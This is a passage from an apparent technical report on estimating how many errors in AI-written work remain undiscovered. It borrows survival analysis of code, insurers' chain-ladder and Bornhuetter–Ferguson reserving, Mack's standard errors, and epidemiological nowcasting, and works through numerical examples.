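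AI-written work is usually newer than the human work in the same data, which makes simple comparisons misleading. If people find errors in both kinds of work at a rate of 0.05 per item per month, but the AI items have been followed for three months and the human items for nine, they will have found errors in 14 per cent of the AI items and 36 per cent of the human ones. In Xia and Miller's data, 75.8 per cent of AI lines and 65.6 per cent of human lines had survived unchanged, although the hazard ratio was slightly above 1. This contrast is probably partly because the AI lines were newer, and differences between projects may explain the rest.

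The bias is worse in a list of found errors. If AI-written work grows as fast as the marked commits on GitHub, a true mean discovery time of 12 months appears in the list as about three months. If the volume of human-written work is steady, the same true mean appears as almost 12 months. A company that compared the two averages could easily conclude that its reviewers found AI errors four times as fast.

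Cox regression removes this bias by comparing items only at the same age, but items can reach that age at different times of year. In the revised *Will It Survive?*, the typical pull request from a supervised assistant dates from 18 June 2025 and the typical human one from 9 April. The assistant's pull request was therefore four months old in October, while the human one reached that age in August. If work on a project slowed towards the end of the year, the assistants' code would seem to last longer.

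Rahman and Shihab tried two corrections. They first kept only pull requests merged from 16 May 2025 onwards. The assistants' code still lasted longer than human code, and Devin's now did too, its hazard ratio falling from 0.95 to 0.61. They then compared only code merged in the same project and the same month. The hazard ratio for the assistants rose from 0.76 to 0.96, with an interval of 0.74 to 1.24. This estimate is imprecise because only 128 of the 657 combinations of project and month contained both kinds of code. Even so, the apparent durability of the assistants' code could be largely an effect of timing.

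Xia and Miller made a similar check by repeating their analysis for August 2025 to May 2026, when both kinds of code were common. The difference in survival between AI and human lines at 90, 180 and 270 days was about the same as in the original analysis. The check covers changes of any kind, so it is less reassuring about bug fixes.

All the pull requests in *Will It Survive?* date from before August 2025, and no statistical correction can make up for the missing data on newer agents. In general, a study that follows code for a year can't include agents released in the past year. Those agents may make fewer errors, or errors that are harder to notice.

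### AI help in "human" code

These studies classify code as human-written if it has no visible sign of AI use, but a developer can paste in an agent's output or accept its suggestions without leaving a trace. Rahman and colleagues examined 200 pull requests from their human group and estimated that 5.5 per cent showed signs of AI authorship that the dataset had missed. Any AI help that left no sign would add to this figure.

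We can estimate how much this matters. Let c be the share of "human" lines that AI wrote, and assume that people change these lines at the same rate as marked AI lines. If the true hazard ratio is θ, the measured ratio is about

θ / (1 − c + cθ).

The hidden AI lines make the two groups more alike, which pulls the measured ratio towards 1. Xia and Miller's ratio of 1.49 for corrective changes corresponds to a true ratio of 1.53 if c is 5.5 per cent, and 1.9 if c is 30 per cent. This correction assumes that unmarked AI lines behave like marked ones. That may be false, because developers who paste in a few lines at a time may check them more closely than they would an agent's complete pull request.

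Labels can also wrongly attribute human-written work to AI. Rahman and Shihab audited 325 pull requests that the dataset attributed to agents and judged that people had written the substantive changes in about 6 per cent of them. Removing the apparently mislabelled ones from their analysis barely changed the hazard ratio.

*Agent or Human?* tries to recognise AI commits from their content when there is no signature. The clearest differences are in the commit messages. Claude Code's typical message is 73 words long, compared with 10 for human commits in the same projects. A detector based on these differences could find some unmarked AI commits, but it would probably miss those where a developer used an agent's code and wrote a short message by hand.

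### Other kinds of work

All these studies follow open-source code, where version control records when each line was written and changed. Reports, contracts and spreadsheets rarely have such a complete history, and corrections may never reach the original file. A company that wants to compare AI and human work of this kind would have to record who or what produced each item, when it was finished and when anyone found an error in it. Assigning tasks at random to AI or people would keep differences in difficulty from distorting the comparison. Reviewers should not know whether AI or a person produced an item, because they may search AI work harder for errors.

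The company would also have to recheck random samples of both kinds of work to separate the number of errors from the speed of discovery. In the example with twice as many AI errors, routine checking finds errors in almost the same share of items in both groups in the first month. A thorough recheck of the remaining items then would find errors in about 19 per cent of the AI items and 9 per cent of the human ones. With those error rates, the company could work out at month 12 that people had found 63 per cent of the AI errors and 86 per cent of the human ones.

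## Counting undiscovered errors as insurers count unreported claims

Insurers have to estimate the cost of accidents that customers have not yet reported, and they cannot do this by rechecking a random sample of customers. Someone who has an accident in December may not claim until March, but the insurer already owes the money. If it left such claims out of the year's accounts, it would overstate its profit and probably charge too little for new policies.

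The law also requires insurers to count these claims. Bornhuetter and Ferguson's *The Actuary and IBNR* (1972) quotes a New York statute that requires reserves for all losses, "whether reported or unreported". IBNR stands for *incurred but not reported*, the insurers' term for losses that have happened but are not yet recorded. Hiabu's *On the relationship between classical chain ladder and granular reserving* (2016) notes that reserves are often the major part of an insurer's balance sheet and that getting them wrong can bankrupt a company. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Statement of Principles Regarding Property and Casualty Loss and Loss Adjustment Expense* (1979) nevertheless describes them as liabilities "not subject to precise valuation".

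The insurers' terms translate easily.

| Insurance | Errors |
|---|---|
| Accident period | Origin period, which defines the cohort |
| Report of a claim | Discovery of an error |
| Time from accident to report | Latency |
| Premium or exposure | Volume of work |
| IBNR claims | Errors made and not yet found |

Bornhuetter and Ferguson also wanted IBNR to include the extra cost of known claims that turn out worse than they first looked. Known errors can turn out worse too, as when OpenAI disclosed only later that the Medicare breach had involved credentials. The examples below only count errors, and assume that each one enters the record on the day someone finds it.

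### The chain ladder

A *reporting triangle* is a table of counts by cohort and by time since origin. The one below covers a company's first four quarters of work by AI agents, as an analyst would see it at the end of the fourth quarter. Each number is the running total of errors found by that point, and the empty cells are for periods that haven't happened yet.

| Quarter of origin | Found by the end of that quarter | One quarter later | Two quarters later | Three quarters later |
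|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| 2 | 60 | 120 | 160 | |
| 3 | 120 | 240 | | |
| 4 | 240 | | | |

The *chain ladder* fills the empty cells by assuming that new cohorts will develop as old ones did. For each step to the right, the analyst takes the cohorts that have completed it and divides their total count after the step by their total count before it. The result is the step's *development factor*. It is (60 + 120 + 240) / (30 + 60 + 120), or 2, for the first step, (80 + 160) / (60 + 120), or 1.33, for the second, and 100/80, or 1.25, for the last. Multiplying a cohort's latest count by the factors for its remaining steps gives its estimated total.

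| Quarter of origin | Found so far | Remaining factors multiplied | Estimated total | Still hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 160 | 1.25 | 200 | 40 |
| 3 | 240 | 1.67 | 400 | 160 |
| 4 | 240 | 3.33 | 800 | 560 |
| Total | 740 | | 1,500 | 760 |

So people have found slightly less than half of the errors, and most of the hidden ones date from the latest quarter.

The same factors correct the latencies. If the first quarter's count has to grow by a factor of 3.33, people find 30 per cent of errors in the quarter when agents make them, another 30 per cent one quarter later, 20 per cent two quarters later and 20 per cent three quarters later. The mean latency, measured in quarters from origin to discovery, is then 1.3. The 740 errors on the list have a mean of only 0.53, because people found 450 of them in the quarter when agents made them.

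The method needs only a spreadsheet, which partly explains its popularity. *Claim Reserving via Inverse Probability Weighting* (Calcetero Vanegas, Badescu and Lin, 2023) cites a 2016 survey in which more than 90 per cent of insurers relied mainly on the chain ladder or a variant of it.

### What the factors estimate

Actuaries used development factors long before the factors had a firm statistical basis. Hiabu shows that each factor corresponds exactly to a discovery hazard in reverse time, the quantity that Lagakos and colleagues estimated for AIDS. In cohorts observed for at least one quarter, 420 errors surfaced within one quarter of origin, and 210 of those surfaced exactly one quarter after origin. The reverse-time hazard q is therefore one half, and the factor is 1/(1 − q), or 2. The other two hazards are 60/240 and 20/100, which give factors of 1.33 and 1.25. If an analyst has already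 corrected a list of found errors for truncation, applying a chain ladder to the same list adds no new evidence.

The insurers' version mainly adds a good way to see what the correction assumes. Calcetero Vanegas and colleagues describe the chain ladder as a form of inverse-probability weighting, like the weights that correct for items dropped from monitoring. A detected error from the latest quarter counts as 3.33 errors, and one from the first quarter counts as one. The ordinary chain ladder gives every error in a cohort the same weight, which makes its estimates less reliable when the mix of errors changes.

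The chain ladder can undercount errors when the mix shifts towards those that take longer to find. Suppose people find half of all "quick" errors in the quarter of origin, but only a tenth of "slow" ones. If every earlier cohort had equal numbers of both, people found 30 per cent overall, as in the triangle. Then the agents move on to harder tasks, and the newest cohort has 200 quick errors and 600 slow ones. People find 100 of the quick errors and 60 of the slow ones. The chain ladder divides these 160 finds by 30 per cent and estimates 533 errors. Multiplying the quick finds by 2 and the slow finds by 10 gives the correct total of 800. Bornhuetter and Ferguson gave the same warning about car insurance, where combining personal and commercial policies is harmless until one kind starts to grow faster.

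The estimate can also be wrong if the growth rate changes, because growth affects how old a quarter's errors are when the quarter ends. In the triangle, the number of errors doubles every quarter, so if growth is steady, more than half of each quarter's errors date from its second half. If growth stopped, errors would be spread evenly over the new quarter and would be about 13 per cent older on average when it ended. If discoveries were spread evenly over an error's first three months, people would have found 13 per cent more of the errors by then, and the estimate for that cohort would be 13 per cent too high. Hiabu proves that a steady linear increase in business, which means slowing percentage growth, makes reserves too high for this reason. If growth sped up, the estimate would be too low. Shorter periods reduce the problem but leave fewer errors in each cell, which makes the factors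 less certain.

### When slower discovery looks like better work

The chain ladder badly underestimates recent errors if latency lengthens. Suppose the agents made 800 errors in the latest quarter, as before, but people found only 120 by its end. The development factors come from older cohorts, so they don't change. The analyst multiplies 120 by 3.33 and estimates 400 errors, half the true number.

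A manager who saw this estimate would conclude that the agents had halved their error rate. The estimated total for all four quarters would fall from 1,500 to 1,100, and the estimated number of hidden errors would fall from 760 to 480, although the true number of hidden errors had risen to 880. More data of the same kind would not help, because 400 errors discovered normally would produce the same triangle.

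Bornhuetter and Ferguson's method makes the estimate less dependent on the latest count. The analyst starts with a *prior*, an estimate of the cohort's total that does not use its discoveries. Let F be the share of errors that people have normally found by the cohort's present age. Then

estimated total = errors found + (1 − F) × prior.

Insurers usually base the prior on premiums, but for errors it could be based on the volume of work. Suppose the company's agents completed 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 items in the four quarters. The chain ladder's totals for the first three quarters each come to two errors per hundred items, so the prior for the fourth is 800 errors. The method then gives 120 + 0.70 × 800, or 680 errors.

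| Latest quarter | True errors | Found | Chain ladder | Bornhuetter–Ferguson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | 800 | 240 | 800 | 800 |
| People find half as many in the first quarter | 800 | 120 | 400 | 680 |
| Agents make half as many errors | 400 | 120 | 400 | 680 |

The new estimate is much better if discovery has slowed but much worse if the agents have improved. The method gives 70 per cent of the weight to the prior and 30 per cent to the chain-ladder estimate. As the cohort ages and F rises, weight shifts from the prior to the discoveries.

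Even when the prior is right, the method does not fully correct for slower discovery. It estimates 560 hidden errors whether people have found 120 or 240, because it still uses the old value of F. If people have found only 120 because discovery has slowed, 680 errors are hidden, and the estimate omits the 120 that people would have found by now at the old rate.

Bornhuetter and Ferguson recommended their method mainly for thin or volatile data, where one unusually large loss could distort a reserve. The method has the same advantage when counting errors. If a reviewer finds 30 errors in one bad batch from the latest quarter, the chain ladder raises the estimate by 100, while their method raises it by 30. In their example, using expected losses gave a reserve of $4.21 million, compared with $3.75 million from the chain ladder. They advised choosing a high prior when in doubt, though "not so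 conservative as to run afoul of the Internal Revenue Service".

A high prior is not enough for errors, because the figure of two errors per hundred items is a chain-ladder estimate from older cohorts and will be wrong for a new agent that makes more or fewer errors. Rechecking a random sample of the latest work would give a better prior that doesn't depend on how fast people usually find errors.

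An increase in latency costs an insurer more when it is growing, as another of their examples shows. An insurer grows by 30 per cent a year and sets its reserve as a percentage of current premiums, based on the late claims that arrived in the latest year for which it has data. In that year, an old cohort whose claims were developing more slowly than before produced $200,000 more in late claims than expected. The formula gives a reserve of $1.95 million, but the insurer needs $3.04 million because the three newest cohorts, all larger, have not yet reached the age at which the extra claims appeared. At a company whose agents' work doubles every few months, the cohorts after the one that first showed a problem would be much larger.

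### Mack's standard errors

For decades the chain ladder gave a single number with no measure of its uncertainty. Mack (1993), in *Distribution-Free Calculation of the Standard Error of Chain Ladder Reserve Estimates*, derived one without assuming any particular distribution for the claims. He did need three other assumptions:

- A cohort's expected next count is its present count times the development factor, whatever path it took to get there.
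- Cohorts are independent of each other.
- The variance of the next count is proportional to the present count.

If f is the factor for one step and n cohorts have completed that step, its variance parameter is

σ² = Σ C (g − f)² / (n − 1),

where C is a cohort's count before the step and g is the factor by which that cohort actually grew. The squared standard error of a cohort's estimated total U is then

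U² × Σ (σ²/f²) × (1/C′ + 1/T),

with one term for each step still ahead. C′ is the cohort's own count before the step, observed or estimated, and T is the combined count of the older cohorts used to calculate f. The 1/C′ part allows for chance in the cohort's own future, and the 1/T part for uncertainty in the factor.

In the triangle above, every cohort grew by exactly the same factors, so all the variances are zero and so is the standard error. Suppose instead that the counts of the first three cohorts grew by factors of 1.8, 1.9 and 2.1 in the first step, and that the later factors were as before. The combined factor is still 2, and σ² is 1.5. The estimate of 800 for the newest cohort then has a standard error of

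800 × √(1.5/4 × (1/240 + 1/210)) = 46.

That gives a 95 per cent interval of about 710 to 890.

A standard error of zero is clearly wrong for counts, which vary by chance even if nothing about the work or the search changes. *The Link Between Classical Reserving and Granular Reserving Through Double Chain Ladder* (Haibu, Margraf and colleagues, 2016) notes that the chain ladder can also be seen as a Poisson model, which gives another way to calculate the uncertainty. A Poisson count of 240 has a standard error of about 15.5, or about 52 when multiplied by 3.33. Mack's formula has better support for large cohorts. *Mack’s estimator motivated by large exposure asymptotics in a compound poisson setting* (Engler and Lindskog, 2024) justifies it by considering what happens as the volume of insured business grows.

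Mack's examples show how irregular real triangles can be. The standard error of the overall reserve was 13 per cent in the first example and 26 per cent in the second, which came from mortgage guarantee insurance. For the newest year alone in the second example, the standard error was 133 per cent, and the known claims had to be multiplied by about 127 to estimate the total. Other methods applied to the same triangle gave overall reserves up to 51 per cent higher than the chain ladder's.

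This uncertainty does not include the possibility that the model is wrong, as Mack himself says. In the case of slower discovery, with the slightly irregular factors and only 120 finds in the newest cohort, the chain ladder gives 400 errors with a standard error of 28. The true total is 800, which is about 14 standard errors above the estimate.

Mack also warns that a major change in how an insurer handles claims can shift the counts of cohorts of different ages together, because it affects all the counts for the same calendar period, which form a diagonal of the triangle. *Measuring the Variability of Chain Ladder Reserve Estimates* (1997) includes a test for these effects. The test would miss a slowdown confined to the newest cohort, because that cohort has only one count and therefore no development factor to compare with the others.

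### Errors later than the triangle reaches

The chain ladder treats the first cohort as complete at 100 errors because no cohort in the triangle is older. Hiabu states the underlying assumption that the longest delay fits within the period on record. If it doesn't, the estimated total includes only errors found within four quarters.

Actuaries account for claims reported after the period covered by the last column by multiplying the estimated total by a *tail factor*. If a fifth of all errors surface that late, the tail factor is 1.25. The estimated total then rises from 1,500 to 1,875, and the number of hidden errors rises by about half, from 760 to 1,135.

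The data cannot supply this factor, so analysts often extrapolate from the factors they have. The factors in the triangle are 2, 1.33 and 1.25. If the excess over 1 halves in each later quarter, the next factors are 1.125, 1.0625 and so on, and their product is 1.27. If the excess falls by 25% each time, as it did in the last step, the product is 2.04. The first assumption gives about 1,900 errors in total and the second about 3,060. Mack later showed in *The Standard Error of Chain Ladder Reserve Estimates* how to include a tail factor in his standard error, but this does not make the factor easier to choose.

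Asbestos is the best-known case in which insurers failed to anticipate claims that arrived very late. Builders used it widely as fireproofing, and the diseases it causes often appear decades after exposure. A triangle covering ten or twenty years would have contained few of the eventual claims, and its last development factors could have been close to 1.

Estimates of asbestos losses kept rising long after the lawsuits had begun. In 2012 AM Best, a company that rates insurers, raised its estimate of the total for American property and casualty insurers from $75 billion to $85 billion and saw "no end to these losses in sight" (Claims Journal, 2012). Four years later it raised the estimate to $100 billion (Insurance Journal, 2016), a third more than before the 2012 revision. Insurers were still recording about $2.1 billion of new losses a year.

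AM Best's *Best’s Special Report* of December 2025 kept the total at $100 billion, with $14.5 billion in reserves for future payments and about $3 billion of expected losses that insurers had not yet funded. But newly recorded asbestos losses rose by 37 per cent in 2024, to $1.5 billion. Risk & Insurance's *P&C Insurers Face Mounting Asbestos Claims Despite Shrinking Reserves* (2025) describes an analysis by S&P Global Market Intelligence that puts reserves at $12.37 billion and the rise in losses at nearly 29 per cent. The two analysts differ by about $2 billion even on the reserves already on the books.

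These figures measure money, and unexpectedly late claims explain only part of the increase. Court awards also grew, lawyers changed their strategies, and better treatment changed the cost of each case. The number of claimants might have been easier to predict. Still, insurers' estimates remained too low for decades, even though they had professional actuaries, a legal duty to estimate unreported losses and a great deal of money at stake. A company with four quarters of data on its agents' errors has much less information on which to base an estimate.

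### Data breaches and software flaws

Published uses of reserving for software defects or errors by AI systems are hard to find. The closest are studies of cyber incidents, which can go undetected for years. *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents* (2022) describes databases in which incidents seem to decline in the most recent years only because many have not yet been recorded. It proposes estimating the distribution of delays and using it to scale up the recent counts.

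Xu, Sun and Zhao (2024), in *Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents*, built a monthly triangle from 859 publicly reported data breaches in the United States between 2018 and 2023. Of the breaches that happened in January 2022, 5 became public that month, 18 more in February, and 91 in total by the end of the year. A chain ladder would have had to multiply the first month's count by about 18. Xu and colleagues instead modelled the count in each cell with a negative binomial distribution whose parameters change with the month of the breach and the length of the delay. When they first tested the model on data simulated from a model of the same form, the correlation between predicted and actual counts was 0.55, so even with the right model much of the variation was unpredictable.

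They left out every breach that took more than a year to become public, because insurers commonly set reserves over one year. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it excludes the longest delays. The breach at the hotel company Marriott could not appear in such a triangle, because *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents* dates it to 2014 and the breach became public in 2018. Xu and colleagues also cite an IBM report in which companies took 204 days on average to identify a breach. If these times followed an exponential distribution with that mean, one breach in six would take more than a year just to identify. The real share is probably higher, since IBM's average includes only identified breaches.

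Software researchers use *vulnerability discovery models*, which are related to the chain ladder. These models fit a curve to the number of security flaws found since a program's release and extrapolate it to estimate how many more flaws people will report. Unlike the chain ladder, they extend the program's own curve instead of using older cohorts to estimate the later part. *A Systematically Empirical Evaluation of Vulnerability Discovery Models* (2013) reported that only the models' own creators had validated them, and that earlier studies had treated all versions of a program as one. This is a serious problem for growing software, because each release adds new flaws to the same curve. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) discusses planting known flaws and comparing what two teams find instead, but warns that such estimates may have little value if developers change the code too quickly.

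### Errors without a claimant

Insurers have an advantage over anyone who counts errors, because people who suffer a loss want to be paid and so usually report it soon. *Modeling the occurrence of events subject to a reporting delay* (2019) studied liability insurance for private individuals at a European company. By the end of August 2004, policyholders had reported all but 2,047 of the 176,671 claims from accidents since January 2000. That left 1.2 per cent missing, compared with 51 per cent of the errors in the triangle above. The missing claims arrived over the next five years, so the company could also check any estimate it had made.

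Unlike insured losses, most errors have no claimant to report them. An unused variable or a wrong figure in a report that nobody acts on may never harm anyone enough to make them complain. People who are harmed may not know it. Services Australia, for example, learned of the break-in at its Medicare portal from OpenAI's email. Finding errors therefore depends largely on how hard a company chooses to look. If it cuts its reviews and finds half as many errors in its newest work, the chain ladder will halve the estimated number of errors in that work, even if the actual number hasn't changed. Managers judged on that estimate would have a reason to search less.

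Even when some errors have claimants, the triangle can look complete while errors are still missing from it. Suppose AI agents send out 1,000 wrong invoices, half of them too high and half too low. Customers who paid too much all complain within a year, and those who paid too little never do. The count levels off at 500 and the last development factor is 1, so an analyst would see no need for a tail factor. The other 500 errors would be found only if someone rechecked invoices that no customer had complained about.

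## Nowcasting when discoveries are recorded late

An error can take weeks to reach the record that an analyst reads after someone finds it. Services Australia, for example, heard about the Medicare breach at least 29 days after OpenAI had found it. The insurance examples avoided this problem by assuming that each error enters the record on the day someone finds it.

A *nowcast* is an estimate of the complete count for a recent period, made while records are still coming in. Economists routinely nowcast gross domestic product and inflation (Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues, 2023, *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany*), and health agencies nowcast infections and hospital admissions. A nowcast of discovered errors corrects only for the delay between discovery and recording, so it leaves out errors that nobody has found.

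### A false decline

Suppose reviewers at a company find 100 errors every month. The company records 50 of them in the month they are found, 30 a month later and the other 20 a month after that. An analyst reads the record at the end of March.

| Month of discovery | Errors found | On record | Share normally on record by that age | Corrected count | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 100 | 100 | 100% | 100 | 0 |
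| February | 100 | 80 | 80% | 100 | 5 |
| March | 100 | 50 | 50% | 100 | 10 |

Discoveries seem to have halved in two months. By the end of April, the count for March will have risen to 80, but the count for April will be only 50. The record therefore always shows a recent decline, which later disappears.

Dividing each count by the share normally on record estimates the true number. This is the chain ladder again, with the discovery date in place of the origin date. The division magnifies chance variation. If each of March's 100 errors has an even chance of being on record, the expected count is 50 with a standard deviation of 5, and dividing by 0.5 doubles that standard deviation to 10. A real fall of 10 per cent in March would therefore be hard to detect, though waiting another month would halve the estimate's standard deviation.

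*Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* (Johnson, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most health agencies don't make even this correction and either publish uncorrected counts or cut off the most recent ones. In the example, cutting off the incomplete months would leave nothing after January. To estimate the shares, an analyst needs either the date each error entered the record or dated copies of the whole record. A database of AI incidents that gives only the date of each incident lacks this information.

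Late recording also affects estimates of latency, because an error is listed only if its latency plus its recording delay is no longer than the time since its origin. If latencies are exponential with a mean of 12 months, people find 22 per cent of errors within three months, but with the delays above, the company has recorded only 17 per cent by then. An analyst who divided the number of listed three-month-old errors by 0.22 would underestimate the total of that age by more than a fifth.

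In a record with a row for every piece of work, an item with no recorded error may contain an error that someone found last week but has not yet recorded. The simplest remedy is to end follow-up two months before the analysis date, because the company has already recorded every error found by then. *Learning Survival Models with Right-Censored Reporting Delays* (2025) instead includes the recording delay in the survival model.

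### Bayesian nowcasting

The ratio method is erratic when few events are recorded at first. McGough, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *Nowcasting by Bayesian Smoothing*, studied dengue fever in Puerto Rico, where only about 4 per cent of cases were recorded in the week symptoms began. The ratio method would multiply that week's count by 25, so one extra report would add 25 cases to the estimate. A week with no reports would get an estimate of zero, however many people had fallen ill the week before.

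McGough and colleagues use a model that also takes account of neighbouring weeks. Applied to errors, with n(t, d) for the number found in month t and recorded d months later, it has four steps:

1. **Occurrences.** The expected number of discoveries in month t is λ(t). Its logarithm equals the previous month's logarithm plus a random step, so neighbouring months tend to have similar numbers. The analyst estimates the typical size of the steps from the data.
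2. **Delays.** The probability that an error enters the record d months after discovery is p(d).
3. **Counts.** n(t, d) follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ(t) × p(d). If the counts vary more than this allows, the analyst can use a negative binomial distribution, which has an extra parameter for the variance.
4. **Empty cells.** A computer draws thousands of combinations of λ and p from their *posterior distribution*, which gives the probability of each combination in light of the recorded counts. For each combination, it draws numbers for the cells that are still empty and adds the errors already on record. The spread of the totals gives the interval.

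Suppose 40 of March's discoveries are on record, and about half should be recorded by now. The ratio method then gives a total of 80. From earlier months, the analyst expects a rate of about 100 a month, with a standard deviation of 10. If this expectation follows a gamma distribution, it carries the same weight as one complete month with 100 discoveries. March adds 40 discoveries from the equivalent of half a month, so the estimated rate is 140/1.5, or about 93 a month. Half of those, about 47, should still be unrecorded. The nowcast is therefore 40 + 47, or 87, with a 95 per cent interval of about 72 to 103. If no March discoveries were on record yet, the ratio method would give zero and the model would give 33.

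In 1994, Lawless published a method for predicting events that have occurred but not yet been reported. Wolffram and colleagues cite it when describing the model that the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, used during the pandemic. *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting* (2025) reports that Höhle and an der Heiden (2014) modelled occurrences and delays together in a Bayesian analysis. *Nowcasting the COVID‐19 pandemic in Bavaria* extends their model and notes that analysts can specify both the occurrence and delay parts flexibly, for example by letting delays differ by date.

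McGough and colleagues compared their method with Höhle and an der Heiden's on 989 weeks of dengue data. The older method produced a nowcast in only 55 per cent of the weeks, because it needed at least one early report. In those weeks, its relative error was about 2.7 times that of the newer method. The comparison somewhat favours the newer method, because the older software could also smooth the number of cases over time, but McGough and colleagues did not use that option. They left it off because it required the analyst to specify dates when the delays changed, and such dates are rarely known in advance.

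### Intervals that are too narrow

The same study shows that an interval can be misleading even when the estimate is good. In the American data, about 82 per cent of influenza-like illnesses were recorded in the week when patients sought care. With about 14,000 cases a week, both methods' estimates were usually within 5 per cent or so of the final number, and the older method was slightly more accurate. But none of the older method's 95 per cent intervals contained the final number. All of the newer method's intervals did, which suggests that those intervals were too wide.

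The older method's intervals were probably too narrow because it did not account for week-to-week variation in the share of cases reported promptly. If each case independently had an 82 per cent chance of prompt reporting, the corrected count would have a standard deviation of about 55 cases, but the method's average error was 609. The share must therefore have varied, as it would if whole clinics sent their figures late. A company's errors can also be recorded in batches, for example when a reviewer files a month's findings on one day, so treating them as independent would make the company's intervals too narrow as well.

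One remedy is to base the interval on the nowcast's past mistakes. The analyst recalculates what the nowcast would have been on earlier dates, compares the results with the now-complete counts, and uses the spread of the differences to set the new interval. This method did well in Wolffram and colleagues' test on COVID-19 hospital admissions in Germany. Eight teams submitted nowcasts every day from November 2021 to April 2022, before anyone knew the final counts. On the day of a nowcast, 50 to 60 per cent of the eventual count was on record, much as in the March example.

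Most methods reduced the error of the uncorrected counts by about 80 per cent, and the best by about 90 per cent, but almost all their intervals were too narrow. The two methods with the most realistic intervals based them on past errors. One of these, a simple ratio method, gave less accurate point estimates than average, but its overall scores were competitive because it represented the uncertainty better.

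Most teams also ignored reports that arrived more than about 40 days late, so their nowcasts were slightly too low. Counts still rose by more than 3 per cent after 70 days. When the team behind the ratio method extended its limit to 80 days, its scores improved. Anyone analysing errors also has to choose a limit, and should state it with the estimate, for example "errors found in March and recorded within a year".

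### Ratios against more elaborate models

Both research teams compared methods using the *weighted interval score*, which favours narrow intervals but penalises those that miss the final count. For a single 95 per cent interval, the score is the width plus 40 times the distance by which the final count falls outside it. An interval of 72 to 103 scores 31 if the final count is 100, but 111 if it is 105. The weighted score combines the scores of several such intervals with the error of the median estimate, and lower scores are better.

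Johnson and colleagues developed the German ratio method into a general software package and tested it on laboratory-confirmed norovirus cases in England. They made nowcasts for each Sunday from November 2023 to March 2024. About a fifth of each week's specimens had not been recorded by the end of that week. The table gives each method's score relative to the ratio method's, and how often its intervals contained the final count.

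| Method | Relative score | 50% intervals | 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised additive model | 0.65 | 59% | 91% |
| epinowcast, a Bayesian model | 0.89 | 58% | 88% |
| Ratio method | 1.00 | 69% | 90% |
| Repeating last week's count | 2.29 | no interval | no interval |

The paper also gives 58 per cent as the coverage of the ratio method's 50 per cent intervals, so it is unclear by how much they were too wide. The generalised additive model, which fits smooth curves to the date and the delay, was clearly the best. However, its developers designed it for these data, and the test covers only one winter. The Bayesian model's advantage was small, and the ratio method did better for days earlier in the week.

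A company could reasonably start with ratios and intervals based on past errors, then check whether a more elaborate model does better on the company's own records. The details of the calculation may matter as much as the choice of model. When Johnson and colleagues reproduced the German ratio method, they found a bug in the original code. Fixing it improved the score across age groups by 9 per cent, while their most successful refinement, using separate ratios for each day of the week, improved it by 7 per cent.

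Using separate ratios for each weekday made the score 26 to 51 per cent worse on the norovirus data. *Nowcast-It* notes that few reports arrive at weekends, which makes separate ratios a sensible idea, but each weekday has only one observation a week. The method therefore had to use older data, and the delays had probably changed in the meantime. Adding weekday effects to a single model avoids this problem by using all the recent data.

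### When recording suddenly slows

In mid-November 2021, patients overwhelmed hospitals in Saxony, and there was a sudden drop in the share of admissions reported promptly. Most of the German nowcasts for the state were then too low because they relied on reporting delays from the preceding weeks. The organisers knew about the disruption and put a warning on their website, but they could not have detected it as quickly from the data alone.

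In the example with 100 discoveries a month, suppose staff shortages halve the number of errors the company records in March. The company then records 10 errors found in January instead of 20, 15 found in February instead of 30, and 25 found in March instead of 50.

| Month of discovery | Errors found | On record at the end of March | Corrected with the usual shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 100 | 90 | 90 |
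| February | 100 | 65 | 81 |
| March | 100 | 25 | 50 |

The ratio method now shows a decline that isn't real. Smoothing helps only a little. If the analyst still expects about 100 discoveries, with a standard deviation of 10, the nowcast for March is 67, and the true number is far outside the interval of 53 to 82.

Errors from older months can reveal the slowdown. The company had recorded 50 of February's errors by the end of that month, so it should have recorded 30 more in March. It recorded only 15, and January's errors show the same shortfall. A model can allow for this by giving each month its own recording rate, the share of waiting errors that the company records in that month. It can then estimate March's slower rate from the January and February errors and apply it to March's own errors, which gives 25/0.25, or 100. But if the slowdown affects only new errors, perhaps because they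 need a longer form, the older months' errors will not show it.

Many nowcasts handle changing delays more simply, by assuming that delays are constant within a recent window. *Nowcasting COVID‐19 deaths in England by age and region* describes one model that holds them constant for 21 days, another for 12 weeks, and a Brazilian one that lets them change gradually. A shorter window adapts faster but leaves less data for estimating the delays. In New York City, where the median delay was two days, *Nowcasting for Real-Time COVID-19 Tracking in New York City* found that a two-week window worked better than a three-week one. For dengue, where delays were much longer, McGough and colleagues found a relative error of about 0.6 with windows of 12 weeks or more and 7.4 with a five-week window.

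They also simulated influenza data in which reporting sped up whenever cases rose. Their method's relative error rose from 0.07 on the original data to 0.30, and the older method's rose from 0.06 to 0.62. If a company records errors faster during a crisis, its nowcast could also become less accurate, exaggerating the number of discoveries when managers are watching it most closely.

Another way to protect a nowcast is to add information that doesn't depend on recording. The most accurate German method predicted hospital admissions partly from the number of positive tests, but it overestimated admissions in January 2022, when the milder Omicron variant made admission less likely. A nowcast of errors could similarly use the number of tasks that agents complete, but it would overestimate discoveries if the agents improved.

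Entries can also disappear from a record. In January 2022 the state of Bremen removed some hospital admissions, presumably because of faulty reports, and the nowcasts made just before were too high. A company that removes false alarms from its list of errors needs to allow for such removals. Neither the ratio method nor the Poisson model above does, because both assume that a cell's count can't be negative.

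### Errors that never reach the record

A nowcast can estimate how many errors will be recorded late, but it can't account for errors that will never be recorded. If only a share q of discovered errors is ever recorded, the expected count in each cell is q × λ(t) × p(d), and only the product q × λ(t) can be estimated from the data, not q and λ(t) separately. If reviewers find 1,000 errors and the company will eventually record 100 of them, a perfect nowcast gives 100. It would also get an excellent score on the tests above, because they compare nowcasts with the final record and not with the true number.

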